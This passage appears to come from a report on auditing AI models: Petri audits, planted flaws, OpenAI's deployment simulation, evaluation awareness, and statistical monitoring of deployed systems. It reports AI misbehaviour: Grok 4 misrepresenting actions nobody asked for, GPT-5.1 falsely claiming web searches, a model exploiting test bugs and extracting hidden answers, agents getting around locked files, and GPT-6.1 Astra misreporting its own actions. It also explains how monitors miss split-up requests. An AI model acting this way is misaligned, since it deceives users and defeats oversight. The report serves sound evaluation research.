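The game was easy in that the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, but harder than usual because even the sound models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Five models are also too few to establish an error rate. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, finding all three saboteurs is consistent with a true hit rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the two sound models is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

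### Petri

Petri is the most widely documented tool for automating such audits. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model gets a short description of a scenario, then plays the user and simulates the surroundings, such as a company's email system, for the model being tested. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other faults.

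The second version came out in January 2026 with 181 scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares recent models. Two auditors ran every scenario and three judges scored each conversation, giving 1,086 scores for each model. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It tended to take actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when questioned.

These scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't rates of harm. As Anthropic explains, they depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke a given fault, and that number is largely arbitrary. If the designers doubled the number of scenarios that tempt a model to lie, its average deception score could rise even though the model hadn't changed. To turn the scores into a safety metric, an auditor would need to know how often such situations arise in use.

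The large number of conversations can also make a comparison look more precise than it is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to test whether removing suspect examples from the training data improves a model's behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, GPT-4.1 scored 2.91 after training on the filtered data, 2.95 on the unfiltered data and 3.04 on a random half of the unfiltered data. Each score is an average over 1,500 conversations, but these covered only 15 types of failure and their scores clustered by type, much like the 960 triage responses that came from 60 patient stories. The paper claims only that filtering beat removing data at random.

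Much of the recent work on Petri aims to make its scenarios more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its measure of how closely an audit resembles real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. Realism can also weaken a test, because models may overlook opportunities for misconduct that are made less obvious, as some did with Petri 2.0.

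Petri 3.0 appeared in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help people see the results as neutral. Users can now modify the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the same software that surrounds it in real use, so the auditor no longer has to invent the tools and instructions (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by starting each audit from the transcript of a real coding session.

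### From planted flaws to natural ones

All of these hit rates come from flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model. A natural flaw might be spread more widely.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way a quirk is trained into a model affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted them so that the models showed it about equally often. The tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers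 had mixed it into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, and generally harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

A planted flaw can also be artificially hard to find if planting it damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published test models with a gentler method. One interpretability tool's results improved most on the models that regained the most general ability.

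Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. The auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. It did much better with models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age when they explained their reasoning. Better-preserved models revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. No simple correction would therefore turn a hit rate on planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

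Auditing tools do find some natural flaws, such as Grok 4's deception. Anthropic's agents also found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into blissful spiritual talk in long conversations. But these discoveries don't show how many flaws the tools missed. Clean results are uncertain too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage. The models may have had no inclination to sabotage the work, or the scenarios may have failed to elicit sabotage.

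A clean audit is more reassuring when auditors catch a larger share of flawed models. Suppose that 5% of new models have a serious hidden flaw and that auditors wrongly flag 20% of sound ones. If they catch 58% of the flawed models, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 2.7%. If they catch only 22%, as on the hardest models, it lowers the probability to 4.9%.

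## Predicting deployed behaviour before release

An audit with a tool such as Petri can show that a model will lie or cheat in some situation, but not how often users will run into that situation. Anthropic adds that a worrying transcript does not show whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

### Why a test score is not a rate

Developers often test new models on hard prompts, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares scores on this set with how OpenAI's models later behaved in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ChatGPT, however, disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violent content,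 appearing in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies compared with 13.7.

A test score can move in the opposite direction from the rate of unsafe replies in deployment. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe replies to hard test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in deployment fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Hard prompts are unrepresentative because testers chose them for causing trouble. Prompts that testers invent can also mislead, because small differences in wording strongly affect the answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked 17 text models and 6 speech models in many ways whether they were human. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%.

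Coverage is another problem. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing but gave 11.4 per 100,000 in deployment, evidently because users made requests that the set didn't contain.

Finally, a model may recognise or suspect that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, its score measures only its behaviour under test.

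Hard prompts are still the best way to check for rare, severe failures, and they can help improve a model. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents. It turned the incidents into tests and found that training the model to do better on them also made it safer in real use. But results on such tests don't show how often a model will fail once deployed.

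### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's answer, published in June 2026, is to replay old conversations with the new model. It calls this deployment simulation:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which deletes the earlier model's reply and everything that followed.
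3. The new model writes its own reply to that message.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and the researchers add any they find to their list.
5. Another AI model, acting as the grader, checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

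If the grader finds 20 false claims of a web search in 100,000 simulated replies, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. The sample contains the ordinary mix of homework, recipes and arguments that people bring to ChatGPT, so the researchers don't have to guess which situations will cause trouble.

Comparing the forecast with behaviour after release is valuable because it lets others see when the developer was wrong. It can't reveal a fault in the grader, though. If the grader misses a subtle kind of lie, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. The grader also counts bad replies rather than the people harmed by them.

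### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Some kinds were disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. A few errors were far larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 (per 100,000 replies) show.

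| Behaviour | Earlier model (GPT-5.2) in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as the earlier model. A developer who saw that forecast could have worked on the problem before launch. But for harassment and fabricated facts, the researchers' predictions would have been more accurate if they had assumed that nothing would change.

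Simulation was more accurate than reusing the earlier model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but on average it was no better. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a prediction that simulation would do better, and they report that the data didn't support it. Simulation did better against forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts scores, and was more accurate for 6 of the 9 behaviours that the set covers.

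OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since these are the changes a developer most needs to know about. For disallowed content, simulation correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so they could not predict any change. Without those three cases, simulation's advantage shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

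For GPT-5.4, simulation also gave a better forecast than the earlier model's rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison favours simulation, because using the earlier model's rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it must be wrong by at least that factor for these behaviours. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change this much.

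The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but not all were made before release. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. Both errors had made simulation look better than it was. The forecasts for the other two models were retrospective.

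To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next.

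Even an accurate forecast can go out of date, because behaviour changes after release. For many behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions while they are deployed.

### An unexpected behaviour, and the floor

The simulation also has to catch misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period they studied, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, perhaps because training had rewarded it for searching. Their automated audit found the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

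One success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence. Two models later, simulation underestimated the rate of the same behaviour by a factor of 21, its worst error for GPT-5.4. Over a billion replies, the forecast rate would produce about 17,000 cases and the actual rate 352,000.

Rare behaviours are a more basic difficulty. OpenAI states that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages:

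1,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 5,000

Although 5,000 clumsy jokes are a nuisance, the same number of replies with instructions that help someone hurt themselves would be a disaster, and the forecast could not have shown it. Under the zero-failure bound, the researchers would need 600,000 replies without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 200,000.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds and found none. Assuming the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A billion replies could still contain more than 28,000 cases of an undetected kind.

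More computing power lets developers detect rarer behaviour, but progress is slow. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, and a developer could also extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test. Neither method would help with dangers that arise only from capabilities the old model lacked, since nobody will have asked the old model to use them in the right way.

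### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat. The agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in a single task, and the files will have changed since the original session. Researchers also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

OpenAI therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes a plausible result. The researchers gave it a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

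They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 for coding. A third model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The third model was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still notice the difference.

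GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones. That check compared GPT-5.4 with itself, so it tests the simulated tools but not whether the method can predict a new model's behaviour. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.5 before staff began working with the model, and forecast more misbehaviour in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown.

### What outsiders can do without the traffic

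Deployment simulation needs many recent conversations, and for ChatGPT only OpenAI has them. OpenAI left out business customers, users who don't let it use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for a hospital that uploads patients' records.

Williams and colleagues tested public data as a substitute for OpenAI's recent traffic by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the recent traffic. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use it to decide where to look more closely, but it is not reliable enough to rank two similar models.

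Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the grader uses to spot dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. WildChat also contains no coding agent sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a total of 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and from traffic from the nonprofit lab Transluce. A collection like this might eventually serve the same purpose for agents as WildChat does for chat.

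### Whether models can tell

Replayed conversations are much harder to distinguish from real use than ordinary tests are. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also had another AI model search GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any passages about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

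| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Models often recognise tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about being tested when solving the mathematics problems, but did so most of the time in the safety tests.

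Developers don't always report how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

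The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose an audit found misconduct in 2% of conversations, all of them among the 57% that awareness didn't affect. If the model recognised tests at random, its rate of misconduct when unaware would be 3.5% (2 ÷ 57). If it recognised exactly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the rate could be as high as 45% (2% + the remaining 43%).

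### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. The models were acting as agents on long tasks in which they came across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide how to respond. People usually worry about the opposite gap, where a model behaves better in a test than in real use.

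The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. For example, an agent that finds a file locked might conclude that the examiners want to see persistence, and so look for a way around the lock, when the test measures whether it respects restrictions. With a real user, the same agent might ask for permission.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming an incorrect one substantially lowered it. Because the researchers controlled the wording, this is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its score. The evidence that wrong guesses about the objective explain the whole gap between tests and real use is weaker, because it rests on a comparison of six models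 and on how well the researchers matched the situations.

A safety score of this kind therefore partly measures how well the model predicted what the examiners wanted. Real behaviour can be better or worse than the score, so a developer can't correct for this by assuming the error always goes in one direction. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between scores and real behaviour directly.

A small experiment on an Anthropic model seems to contradict the finding that mentioning a test makes no difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in an environment that tempted it to. Telling it in one added sentence that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment.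 It may also conflict with OpenAI's finding less than it seems to, because the words "measures agent behaviour" give the model information about the objective as well as the fact of a test.

Cheating can make it unclear what a score means. When the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports that the result depends heavily on how one counts these attempts, and that the wording of the test instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

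### Who appears to be asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Some coding tools show the model the user's email address, including when the user is a tester. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this effect for Transluce by giving Claude the same questions under 280 identities, 70 from each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

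The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often as it did with anyone else.

Some individuals made a much bigger difference. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious when it appeared to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when it appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender. If either tested how Claude handles such requests while logged in under her own name, the result would not hold for an ordinary user. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families. When the user was Askell, 22 models reported lower confidence, and the drop was statistically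 significant for 16.

Testers can't easily correct for this. When Zhong and colleagues ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, different people produced the largest effects. Reading the model's reasoning seldom helps either. Recognition of the user appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces but in less than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, even though their behaviour still changed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

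One precaution is to run tests under a range of ordinary identities. Deployment simulation does not use the examiner's identity, but OpenAI removes identifying information first, so the method would also miss any behaviour that depends on recognising a particular user.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replied that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate problems. Replaying old conversations with an unreleased model partly addresses both concerns, as long as the new problems arise in response to old requests.

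### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Pre-release tests led OpenAI to cancel a model launch in September 2026. The company had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says they tested whether the model stays within the scope its user has authorised and whether it reports its own actions accurately.

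To make this decision, OpenAI needed to know only that the new model was worse than the old one at something important, not how often it would cause harm. A test can establish this difference even if its scores bear little relation to real use. The comparison depends on both models interpreting the tests equally well. If Astra more often misinterpreted what the examiners wanted, as the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did to varying degrees, some of the difference could come from the test. Even so, when an agent can act on a user's accounts and files, delaying a safe release does less harm than releasing an unsafe model.

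OpenAI can check its forecasts only for the models it releases, because a model it withholds has no observed rate in public use to compare with the forecast. It can therefore learn when it was too lenient in releasing a model, but not when it was too strict in withholding one.

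## Auditing systems in use

Once a system is in use, auditors can count its failures instead of forecasting them. Suppose a regulator lets a triage chatbot stay on the market as long as it gives dangerous advice in no more than 1% of emergencies. Clinicians label emergency conversations as safe or dangerous as they come in, and the auditor keeps checking whether the labels are consistent with that limit.

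Vadlamani and colleagues argue in a position paper that auditors should treat fairness, safety and legal compliance as constraints, and continually estimate the risk that a deployed system is breaking one. Statisticians have already built much of what they propose.

### Why daily checks produce false alarms

An ordinary significance test with a 5% cut-off wrongly flags a system that is exactly at its limit about one time in twenty. This holds only if the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. An auditor who tests each day's cases separately has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰).

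Testing the running total each day is better, because successive totals overlap, but it still produces too many false alarms. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studied this practice at companies that compare two versions of a web page by showing them to different visitors. Stopping at the first significant result can more than double the false alarm rate within 10,000 observations, and a false alarm is certain if testing continues indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation with a check after every 10 survey respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too many false alarms, while a test designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

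The auditor could avoid the problem by testing once a year, but a chatbot that became dangerous in February might then stay in use until December.

### Betting against the system

A sequential test lets the auditor look after every case. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets, before seeing each label, that the chatbot is over its limit. The odds are fair for a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time. If p is the failure rate the auditor bets on, each case multiplies the stake as follows:

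after a dangerous answer: stake × p ÷ 0.01

after a safe answer: stake × (1 − p) ÷ 0.99

With p = 3%, a dangerous answer triples the stake and a safe one reduces it by about 2%. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. At a lower rate, the auditor can expect to lose money.

The auditor starts with a stake of $1 and signals a breach when it reaches $1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is $20. If 1,000 auditors each bet $1 against a chatbot that is within its limit, and stop if they reach $20, they can expect to end with at most $1,000 between them, which is enough for only 50 of them to have $20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often they check and however long they continue.

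If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by this much per case:

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0132

ln 20 ÷ 0.0132 ≈ 227

Detecting the breach therefore takes roughly 230 labelled cases, about seven of which contain dangerous advice. If clinicians label a random one in ten, the chatbot will have handled 2,300 emergencies by then and given dangerous advice in about 70. Small breaches take much longer to detect.

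| True failure rate (limit 1%) | Labelled cases needed with the best bet | Total cases if one in ten has a label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,700 | 27,000 |
| 3% | 230 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 21 | 210 |

An auditor needs to know the true rate to choose the best bet. One who keeps betting on 3% when the true rate is 1.5% will tend to lose money and may never signal the breach. The usual solution is to adjust the bet as results come in, which preserves the guarantee as long as each bet depends only on earlier cases.

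The method also works well with many limits at once. An auditor who watches 20 groups of patients can divide the 5% among them by waiting for $400 in each group instead of $20. Detecting a 3% rate then takes about 455 labelled cases per group, only twice as many as with the $20 threshold.

### Auditing fairness by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use the same idea to test whether a system treats two groups equally. In each round, the auditor receives one decision about a member of each group, and the stake changes as follows:

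new stake = stake × (1 + λ × (decision for group A − decision for group B))

For hiring software, a decision is 1 if the applicant advances and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women. The best bet is λ = 0.2, which multiplies the stake by 1.2 when the man in a pair advances and the woman doesn't, and by 0.8 in the reverse case. The test detects the difference after about 300 pairs. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

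Few regulators would object to a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, so Chugg and colleagues offer a version with a tolerance. The auditor splits the stake between two bets, one that group A is ahead by more than the tolerance and one that group B is.

One study compared a betting method for detecting unfairness with repeated ordinary tests, using data on credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. Uncorrected tests sometimes detected unfairness sooner than betting, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Tests corrected by using a stricter cut-off each time were usually slower than betting. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected tests then sometimes exceeded their intended false alarm rate, while the betting method stayed within it.

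### Where the guarantee can fail

The labelled cases have to be representative. If clinicians label only the conversations that look worst, the failure rate in that sample will be higher than the true rate. Chugg and colleagues allow uneven sampling if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results to compensate.

Clustered failures can also cause a false alarm. If one patient asks three times about the same chest pain and gets three dangerous answers, a $1 stake rises to $27 and the auditor signals a breach because of a single patient. Counting patients instead of messages prevents this.

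A low failure rate early in an audit delays the detection of a later increase. Suppose the chatbot fails in only 0.5% of its first 1,000 labelled cases. An auditor who bets on 3% throughout will have less than a millionth of the original stake left. If an update then raises the failure rate to 3%, detecting the change will take about 1,350 further cases, instead of the 230 it would take with the original stake intact.

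*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by spreading the stake over bets that begin at different times. With 52 equal bets, one for each week of the year, the bet that starts in the week of the update has to grow by a factor of 1,040, which takes about 530 cases.

Zhou and colleagues focus mainly on auditors who choose cases as they go, looking for weak spots. Such an audit can test whether a system performs acceptably for every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases, but it can't measure the system's average failure rate because the auditor seeks out hard cases.

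One study tested an automated auditor on software that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or drug use. People had already checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The software agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% by category. If the required minimum were 83%, the software would pass on average but fail in some categories. The automated auditor learned to sample the weak categories and needed fewer labels to reveal these failures than auditors with fixed sampling plans.

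A pass means little if the auditor is bad at finding faults. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems with a planted weakness, though an auditor who knew where it was could expose it with 15 to 25 cases.

### Conformal risk control

An auditor who bets can only report that a system has broken its limit. Conformal risk control is a way to keep the system within the limit by adjusting a threshold. For example, the triage chatbot could answer only when its confidence exceeds a certain level, and otherwise pass the patient to a nurse. The developer tries different levels on n labelled cases and picks the lowest one that satisfies:

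(dangerous answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 499 cases and a 1% limit, the chatbot may give at most four dangerous answers. The calculation adds 1 to the number of dangerous answers because it treats the next, unseen case as a failure, and five out of 500 is exactly 1%.

The method guarantees that the chance of a dangerous answer in the next case is at most 1%, averaged over all the sets of labelled cases the developer might have drawn. The chance could be higher if the developer's particular set happened to contain unusually few dangerous answers. With 99 cases and no dangerous answers, the chatbot meets the 1% limit, but the zero-failure bound would show only that its rate is below about 3%.

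The limit is also a share of all cases, including those the nurse handles. If the chatbot refers 90% of patients to the nurse and gives dangerous advice to 1% of all patients, one in ten of its own answers is dangerous. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends reporting how many cases a system answers alongside how often it breaks its limit, because a system that declines every case never breaks its limit.

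The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Raising the threshold must never increase the number of dangerous answers, and the old and new cases must be exchangeable, which means any order of the cases was equally likely. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but a flu season or a model update can still violate it.

Vadlamani and colleagues' main example is conformal fairness, which some of them helped to develop. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. The auditor uses fresh cases to check whether these sets treat different groups alike. This audit has the same weakness, because the fresh cases must be exchangeable with the ones the developer used for calibration.

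*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares fixed thresholds with thresholds that keep adapting to new results. A fixed threshold calibrated on one part of a dataset and applied to a later part exceeded the risk limit in 15 of 25 set-ups, while an adaptive threshold exceeded it in only one. On a different dataset, both versions exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs, and the remaining runs met it by declining to answer almost everything. Adjusting a threshold can't make a system both safe and useful if the system is bad at its new task.

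### Scoring the logs

All these methods need labels, and expert labels are expensive, so many companies have another AI model score their logs. The scorer's own errors can easily outnumber the failures. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. For a chatbot exactly at its 1% limit, the share it flags is:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9%

An auditor who treated all these flags as correct would soon report a breach that hadn't happened. Scoring more logs would make the figure more precise without correcting the error.

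The auditor can correct the figure by having clinicians check a random sample:

estimated failure rate = share the model flags in all logs + (share the clinicians label dangerous − share the model flags, both in the sample)

If the model flags 2.9% of all logs and 3% of the sample, and the clinicians find that 1% of the sample is dangerous, the estimate is 0.9%. The clinicians' labels remove the model's bias, and the model's scores reduce the random error that comes from having few labels.

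*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into a sequential test. The researchers monitored a small language model as it answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 scored only by another model. The average error rate since the start exceeded its limit at step 280. Using true labels alone, the test raised the alarm at around step 530. Adding model scores brought this forward to step 509 with the weakest scorer and step 450 with the strongest. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter test would take longer.

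*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which several AI judges score every case and an algorithm selects which scores people check, while keeping to a target rate.

Some monitors detect individual incidents instead of estimating a failure rate. OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to watch for misconduct by AI agents. AiNews reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and none triggered the most serious kind. These alerts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, partly because staff triggered many of them by deliberately provoking the agents.

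The monitor also flagged every conversation that staff had reported themselves. This check is useful, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If staff had reported 30 conversations, the monitor could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases, and probably more of the subtle ones that people also overlook. Company monitors have also missed behaviour that staff noticed first. When OpenAI reran earlier incidents through an improved monitor, the monitor caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones it missed to be minor.

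*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests judging a monitor by the severe actions it misses, the burden of its false alarms, how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they have any outside effect. If a system handles a million conversations a day and its monitor flags one in 1,000, reviewers get 1,000 alerts a day, which take about 83 hours to review at five minutes each.

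Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a monitor scoring one reply at a time can also miss a harmful request if the user splits it into innocent-looking steps. They therefore want monitors to follow whole conversations and anything the system stores in memory between them.

### Detecting drift without ground truth

True labels may arrive months late or never, and treatment can change the outcome a label would record. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a sequential test that accepts delayed labels, but late labels also delay its alarm. Many drift detectors therefore monitor changes in a system's inputs, outputs or stated confidence.

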